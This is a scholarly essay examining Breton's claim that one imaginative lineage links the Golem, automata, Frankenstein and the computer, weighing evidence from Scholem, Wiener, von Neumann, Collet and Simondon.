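Breton saw a paradox in how attempts to copy the mind fail. On page 102 of *À l'image de l'Homme*, in a passage that Michelsen translates, he writes that every form of intelligence could be considered human, and that no program of his day could claim to work as the human brain does. As a result, each time artificial intelligence achieves something, the achievement no longer concerns the field and takes on "a significance in another sense". English speakers know a similar pattern as the "AI effect". For example, reading printed letters was once a problem for artificial intelligence, but when programs could do it reliably, they became office software.

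This helps Breton in one respect, because if every success drops out of the field, nobody ever finishes the creature, and the old story can go on giving researchers a purpose. But the paradox also depends on a standard that the cyberneticians had given up. For Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, a machine that does the same thing as an animal belongs in the same class, whatever goes on inside it. A successful program stops counting as intelligent only if one looks inside, finds that it doesn't work like a brain and treats that as disqualifying. Breton's argument reaches the computer by comparing behaviour, but the paradox depends on comparing mechanisms. He could say that he is only describing how people in the field behave, and that the inconsistency is theirs. But the first half of the passage reads like his own opinion.

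Anders Michelsen, an art historian in Copenhagen, thinks the paradox matters more than Breton realised. The book version of his essay is *The imaginary of the artificial* (in *New Media, Old Media*, ed. Wendy Hui Kyong Chun and Thomas Keenan, Routledge, 2006, pp. 233–247). He argues that the pioneers, from Turing in the 1930s to the postwar Macy conferences on cybernetics, were struggling with "something different" from an image of man. They may have started from the human being, but they were inventing a new kind of artificial thing that does not fit the old opposition of man and machine. Michelsen borrows Breton's own phrase for it, "a force without precedent".

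One of the two main figures Michelsen cites in support is W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist. In a 1947 note, Ashby asked whether a machine could follow fixed laws and still reorganise itself, and answered that it could. If one of its variables can take only two values, the rest of the system starts to follow a different pattern when that variable flips, without anyone intervening. Michelsen says this has little or nothing to do with the human being. But he also reports that Ashby's proof that such systems are possible was the human nervous system, which obeys physics and chemistry and reorganises itself all the time. Ashby therefore supports Michelsen's argument less than Michelsen suggests.

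Von Neumann offers a stronger case. In 1948 he imagined an automaton floating in a reservoir of loose parts, from which it would assemble a copy of itself that could then do the same. A year later he argued that there is a critical level of complexity, below which automata can only produce simpler ones and above which they can produce automata more complex than themselves. His list of parts included a "muscle", a "cutting organ" and a "rigid member", and Michelsen points out that one can't tell whether the muscle would be organic or mechanical. The automaton could reproduce without looking human, whereas the robots of *R.U.R.* look human but cannot reproduce.

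Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine still imitates something, because living things reproduce. He had moved from the image of man to the image of life, which is a smaller change than Michelsen suggests. Breton's book ends with projects for artificial life, so Breton may have counted this wider imitation as part of the same story. That would preserve the lineage but make it less specifically about the image of man.

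### Memory and creation

None of this requires Breton to believe that the imitation works, and in his 1992 article "Création et mémoire", whose subtitle refers to "the limits of artifice", he denies that it does. He argues that a computer's memory is not comparable with a person's, so one can credit the machine with creation only by distorting words.

Breton attacks the comparison between brain and computer on memory, where von Neumann had made it most confidently. Collet quotes von Neumann admitting that a memory in the nervous system was pure conjecture, then defending the hypothesis on the ground that all experience with computers confirmed it. She observes that he was using the copy to explain the original. Breton rejects the comparison in both directions. A computer stores data at an address and returns them unchanged, while a person's memories fade, change and are part of that person's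 life. These examples are not Breton's, but they show the kind of difference that would support his view.

AI systems in late 2026 prove mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, which bears directly on Breton's conclusion about creation. Such a proof is new, and it is hard to see how saying that the system produced it distorts any word. Breton could answer that creation is a human activity by definition, and the summary of his article does call it a "fundamental human activity", but then no machine's work could be evidence for or against his conclusion. The same proofs make it harder to defend his statement that every known intelligence is human.

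The proofs don't refute Breton's premise about memory, since a system can find a proof without remembering anything as a person does. But they undermine the step from that premise to his conclusion, because a machine with a quite different memory has done work that people call creative when a mathematician does it. They don't affect the founding narrative, since a theorem proved in 2026 can't settle what von Neumann had in mind in 1945.

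## Does one lineage connect them?

Breton claims that one lineage connects artificial creatures from the Golem to the computer, which takes more than a resemblance to establish. The earlier stories must really predate the creatures they are said to have inspired, and at least some of the makers must have known those stories and acted on them. The creatures must also have enough in common to count as one family. Since Breton wants the lineage to account for the computer, it must also explain something that the ordinary history of calculation leaves out.

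### Did the makers know the stories?

In 1963 the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, Israel, finished a computer to replace its first, WEIZAC. When Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, heard about the new machine, he suggested calling it Golem Aleph, or "Golem number one". Chaim Pekeris, the mathematician in charge, agreed on condition that Scholem explain the name at the dedication. Scholem did so on 17 June 1965, in a speech that the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot* quotes at length.

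Much of Scholem's speech was playful. Rabbi Loew's Golem depended on combinations of twenty-two letters, while the computer needs only zero and one, a simplification he thought the old Kabbalists would have welcomed. Both run on energy, the Golem's from the name of God and the computer's from electricity. He conceded that the computer had no human beauty but hoped there were beauties inside it. He also thought it could learn from its mistakes to some extent, but doubted that the Golem could. According to Collet, Scholem found that both lacked speech and the spontaneous intelligence it reveals, although Jeremiah's golem, which he also discussed, argues fluently with its makers. He ended by asking the new Golem and its creator not to destroy the world.

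The Washington Examiner's *What we can learn about AI from Jewish myth* reports that Scholem also credited von Neumann and Wiener with the "magic" behind the modern Golem. Collet adds that he called them Loew's spiritual descendants. This is the link Breton needs, but Scholem drew it after the work was done. A newspaper clipping in the National Library of Israel's *WEIZAC and GOLEM* shows that the name was in use by December 1963, before the speech but after the machine was designed. The institute wanted a new name because the machine's circuits were so different from WEIZAC's, and a scholar of mysticism supplied one.

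Wiener is a more promising case. Collet recounts that Wiener discovered at fifteen that he was Jewish, when he heard a teacher ask his father about the family's supposed descent from the medieval philosopher Maimonides. His parents had hidden it from him. Later he liked to present himself as a spiritual descendant of Rabbi Loew. He also compared his father, who had trained him relentlessly as a small boy, to Pygmalion, and himself to the statue. Wiener therefore knew the stories of the Golem and Pygmalion, and used the second to make sense of his childhood. But the memoir Collet quotes came out in 1953, five years after Wiener's founding book on cybernetics, so it can't show what he was thinking when he wrote that book.

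Collet has found a possible route by which von Neumann could have learned of the Golem. As a student in Berlin, von Neumann took advice from Theodore von Kármán, a mathematician who was proud to descend from Rabbi Loew and regarded him as the first genius of applied mathematics. It is quite possible that von Kármán told him about the Golem, though Collet cites no letter or conversation in which he did.

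Breton's best reply is that an engineer needn't have a particular legend in mind, because the culture around him is full of stories descended from it. In his 2000 article on Asimov, Breton argues that science fiction fed the imagination of the Internet's creators and served them as a guide for action. He mentions surveys in which it is the most widely read genre among people in computing. One can check this claim by asking engineers what they read, and it is probably right for later generations. It explains less about the 1940s, since Asimov began writing about robots only in 1939. Still, a name given to one machine after it is built may inspire the next. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Weizmann Institute Constructs Electronic Computer of Great Speed*, the Rehovot scientists were already planning a "Super Golem".

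### The Golem of Prague came late

Rabbi Loew died in 1609. The earliest evidence that anyone credited him with a Golem dates from 1836, according to The Seforim Blog's *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature*. The printed version appeared in 1841. By 1836, Vaucanson's flute player was nearly a century old and *Frankenstein* had been in print for eighteen years. How Loew became the hero of the legend is still unknown, according to the Jewish Museum Berlin.

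Some of the apparent evidence for an older legend is forged. In 1909 Yudel Rosenberg, a Polish rabbi, published a book about Loew's miracles and attributed it to Loew's son-in-law, Isaac Katz. He described in detail how he had got hold of the rare manuscript. Collet calls his documents false, but most of the leading rabbis received the book with respect, as The Seforim Blog notes. One reason was that Rosenberg hadn't invented the idea of Loew's Golem, so it surprised nobody. His version appeared exactly three hundred years after Loew's death and only eleven years before *R.U.R.*

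The late date matters more because the older golems mostly lack the qualities that make the Prague Golem look like a computer. Rava's man is a one-off, and later rabbis took little interest in him, according to the Jewish Review of Books' *Brave New Golems*. Scholem saw the medieval golem as a contemplative exercise, not a servant. The encyclopedia article in the Jewish Virtual Library describes an early twelfth-century commentary that treated even the Talmudic calf this way. According to the commentary, the sages created the calf for purely symbolic reasons, and when they wanted to eat it they forgot everything they had learned. The calf is an odd ancestor for a data-processing machine, because putting it to practical use defeated its purpose.

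Breton can answer with Elijah of Chelm, whose dangerous golem appears in an account of 1674, sixty-four years before Vaucanson's flute player. Jacob Grimm published a short German version of the Polish legend in 1808, ten years before *Frankenstein*. Only the golem's move to Prague came after both. This is a good reply because it preserves Breton's order of events, but it moves the useful start of the line from antiquity to the seventeenth century, and there is no sign that Vaucanson had heard of the Chelm legend.

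The dates also allow influence in the other direction. When people told the Prague story in the 1830s, celebrated automata had been around for a century, and the Golem's program-like obedience may owe something to them. Nobody seems to have shown this, but if it is true, the Golem resembles machines partly because machines influenced the story.

### Gifts, stolen secrets and the absence of women

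Collet sorts the creatures by how they come to life. She calls a creature *magical* if its maker only shapes it and wishes for it to live, and a miracle grants the wish, as with Pygmalion's statue. Geppetto carves Pinocchio because he wants a little boy, and is astonished when the wood talks. Such stories end well, in her view, because life arrives as a gift and the maker learns nothing forbidden. She calls a creature *Promethean*, after the Titan who stole fire from the gods, if its maker intended from the start to animate it by seizing a secret. He then loses control of the creature and disaster follows, less because the creature lives than because a man has obtained the secret.

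The division fits Pygmalion and *R.U.R.* well, but several other stories fit it less well. Jeremiah and his son seize the secret deliberately, yet suffer nothing worse than a lecture. In her 2023 article, Collet herself blames Victor Frankenstein, as Girard does, for deserting his creature and not for bringing it to life. She divides the blame for Hadaly between Edison and Ewald, since Edison provides only the likeness and escapes, while Ewald, whose belief animates her, suffers. The flute player fits neither description, because Vaucanson set out to build a machine that played the flute and succeeded.

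The division is awkward for Breton because it puts Pygmalion's statue and the Golem, which both stand at the start of his lineage, in different families. The computer would belong with the Golem, because people made it on purpose by working out a secret, yet Wiener chose the statue to explain what an image of a machine is. Collet doesn't draw this conclusion. She classes both kinds as artificial creatures because their makers design and build them, they have some will of their own, and they borrow the techniques of their time. If they borrow the techniques of their time, one would expect a change from clay to clockwork to electronics, so that change is no objection to the lineage.

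Changes in what the makers copy are harder to explain away. After the shift from movement to intelligence, Nascimento sees another in recent robotics, which tries to recreate whatever makes bodies and minds alive. An early forerunner in her account is the pair of "tortoises" that the British researcher Grey Walter built after the war, small wheeled machines that moved towards a light and avoided obstacles. Walter was imitating life, but not man. He wanted the tortoises to act like an animal without having to look like one, and presented them as scientific imitations of life that were no longer amusements.

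The stories give Breton better evidence of descent. Asimov wrote "Robbie" (1940), about a robot nursemaid who saves a little girl's life, as an attack on what he called the "Frankenstein complex", and he later named the Golem as another example of the superstition he opposed. He knew the older stories and was answering them, so the literary lineage from Shelley to Asimov is about as certain as a literary lineage can be, even if one doubts that it extends to the laboratory.

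Collet takes several things from Breton, including the near-universality of the myths, the ordinary materials, and the account of von Neumann's technical choices. She adds her own classification and an argument about gender. She thinks the makers' habit of creating without women reveals a fantasy of fathering something alone, and that the early computer scientists shared it. She compares this fantasy with the historian David Noble's thesis, in a 1992 book, that Western science has spent a thousand years pursuing a child without a mother. She takes a motive for it from the anthropologist Françoise Héritier: only women can give birth, both to daughters like themselves and to men's sons, and the fantasy would cancel that privilege.

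Breton had come close to this in *La tribu informatique*, where he wrote that the tribe of computer enthusiasts reproduces itself, in fantasy, through a union of man and machine, and excludes women as unwanted competition. Collet has never entirely agreed, because if the machine took the woman's place, the man would again need a partner, and the fantasy appeals because he needs nobody. In her formula, he reproduces *through* machines, not *with* them. Her version fits the Golem better, since no rabbi treats the clay as a partner, but it fits Pygmalion less well, because he marries his statue and has a child with her.

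Her evidence has a weakness. The 2008 paper lists creation by a man alone among the features that define an artificial creature, so all her examples have male makers by definition. Men also dominated nearly all engineering in the 1940s, so their presence doesn't distinguish the computer from other engineering of the time. Collet is fair about the exceptions. She names Ada Lovelace and Grace Hopper among the computer's parents, and points out that Asimov gave his robot company something like a parental couple, the research director Alfred Lanning and the robot psychologist Susan Calvin.

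If Collet is right about the motive, this gives Breton's lineage only limited support, because men in different centuries who envied women's power to give birth could have arrived at the same fantasy independently. Collet also thinks the fantasy faded. By the early 1980s, she writes, fictional artificial intelligences were no longer their programmers' children. Skynet, in *The Terminator* (1984), becomes conscious by itself, and soon afterwards hackers were dreaming more of whole virtual worlds than of artificial beings. By her chronology, the old story was already fading when Breton extended it to virtual creatures.

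### Does the lineage explain the computer?

In his 1990 review in *Technology and Culture*, I. Bernard Cohen faulted Breton's 1987 history for passing over the technical details. Bade thinks Cohen simply wanted nothing to do with philosophy. That may be true, but it answers only half of the objection. A philosopher can describe what the founders believed without covering the technical details, but if he says those beliefs explain why the machine exists, he is making a historical claim, and the details matter. Cohen's complaint applies more strongly to the 1995 book, which relies on the story to explain more.

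The Rehovot computers are a good test, because no machine had a better claim to the Golem's name. Pekeris worked on computational methods for physical problems, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Chaim Leib*. He first thought of building a computer while working for the US Navy during the Second World War, according to Weizmann USA's *Advancing Technology*. The institute spent a fifth of its research budget on WEIZAC during a period of national austerity, and Einstein, who sat on an advisory committee, needed some persuading. The machine nicknamed "Golem" could calculate to nineteen decimal places and plot ocean tides and currents, and the scientists wanted the Super Golem for weather forecasts. The need to study tides and forecast weather explains why Pekeris wanted these machines, without any appeal to the legend.

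Nascimento offers a rival ancestry for the program, suggesting that the first programmable machine was Joseph-Marie Jacquard's loom of 1801, in which punched cards controlled the weaving. Breton could use this to support his case, since the Jaquet-Droz writer had changeable instructions some thirty years earlier, and Vaucanson later built an automatic loom that Jacquard improved. The makers of artificial people did hand something down to the makers of computers, but it was a mechanism rather than a human likeness. Jacquard could use Vaucanson's ideas without caring about his flute player.

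Breton's strongest defence on this point is that the need to calculate explains why people built calculators, but not why they built the computer, a general machine that can follow any set of instructions. Perhaps only people who had the brain in mind would have tried to build something so general. I think this is partly true of von Neumann, who regarded a logical description of the brain as the ultimate goal of science.

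Collet, at least, describes him that way. But a general machine also has a practical advantage, because a laboratory that can afford only one computer can use it to calculate tides one month and something else the next.

The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon raised a different objection in *Du mode d’existence des objets techniques* (1958). He argued that the robot, understood as a double of man, doesn't exist. He considered it a product of imagination and illusion, no more a machine than a statue is a living being. He observed that an educated person would never attribute good or bad intentions to the figures in a painting, yet the same person talks of machines that threaten humanity. He found that people in his culture held contradictory attitudes toward machines, treating them as mere assemblages of useful matter but also as robots with hostile intentions, whose revolt they hoped to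 prevent by keeping them enslaved.

Simondon and Breton agree that the myth is real and widespread, and Breton too denied that the computer had succeeded as a copy of man. They differ over what we can learn from the myth. Simondon thinks it gets in the way of understanding machines, so for him a history that explains the computer through the robot starts from the confusion he wanted to clear up. Breton could reply by citing the same page, where Simondon says that man tries to build a thinking machine and dreams of one that wills and lives, so as to be free of danger and weakness. If people really are trying to build such a thing, a false idea of machines can still be one of their reasons for building them. This reply seems right, and it limits Simondon's objection to the question of what machines are. It doesn't establish how many of the people who built them had that dream.

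In *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* (February 2025), the philosopher Anne Alombert applies Simondon's criticism to current technology. She objects to the term "artificial intelligence", and to talk of digital minds that threaten humanity, because both repeat the mythical picture of the robot. Drawing on Georges Canguilhem, who supervised Simondon's thesis, she adds that scientists may legitimately use the brain as a model for research, but advertisers then turn the metaphor into propaganda, which hides the people who make the decisions behind an anonymous machine. In her view, we face an industrial revolution that automates mental work. Breton thinks the story gives the builders a purpose, while Alombert thinks it mainly serves the companies that sell the product. These can both be true, but her argument is about how people describe these systems and doesn't settle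 what the systems can do.

### Reception and later work

Bade is the book's warmest reader and credits Breton with remarkable insights into how human beings imagine what it is to be human. But he was introducing an author he had translated, and he doesn't say whether the single lineage convinced him. By his count, Breton's books had appeared in ten languages, from Arabic to Vietnamese, before any came out in English. He was puzzled that English-speaking specialists in library and information science had ignored *Le culte de l'Internet* for a decade. They were even less likely to read *À l'image de l'Homme*, which had no English edition.

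Breton's 2000 article discusses Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* (1957), in which the people of the planet Solaria live alone on vast estates and find physical meetings disgusting. They visit one another as three-dimensional images, and robots in human form carry the communication. Breton reads this as a fairly exact anticipation of the Internet and as a warning about a new individualism, in which other people appear only when one wants them and in a form one controls. He writes about the people and gives the robots little importance, although he had traced a line of artificial creatures five years earlier in *À l'image de l'Homme*. He remarks that the robots' human shape is the only real difference from actual networks, where it has disappeared "for the moment". His bibliography omits the 1995 book.

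Others have also written on the subject without using the book. Collet drew on it for several points in 2008, but her 2023 article, which covers much of the same ground, discusses only Breton's *La tribu informatique*. It is hard to find any work from 2025 or 2026 that cites the book, even where the subject is almost the same. Elmeriah (2026), for example, does not list Breton in her bibliography, although she argues in *Mythes technologiques et subjectivités éclatées* that stories about artificial intelligence rework old myths. She finds Prometheus in the designer whose creation escapes him, and Pygmalion in *Her* (2013), a film about a man who falls in love with a synthetic voice.
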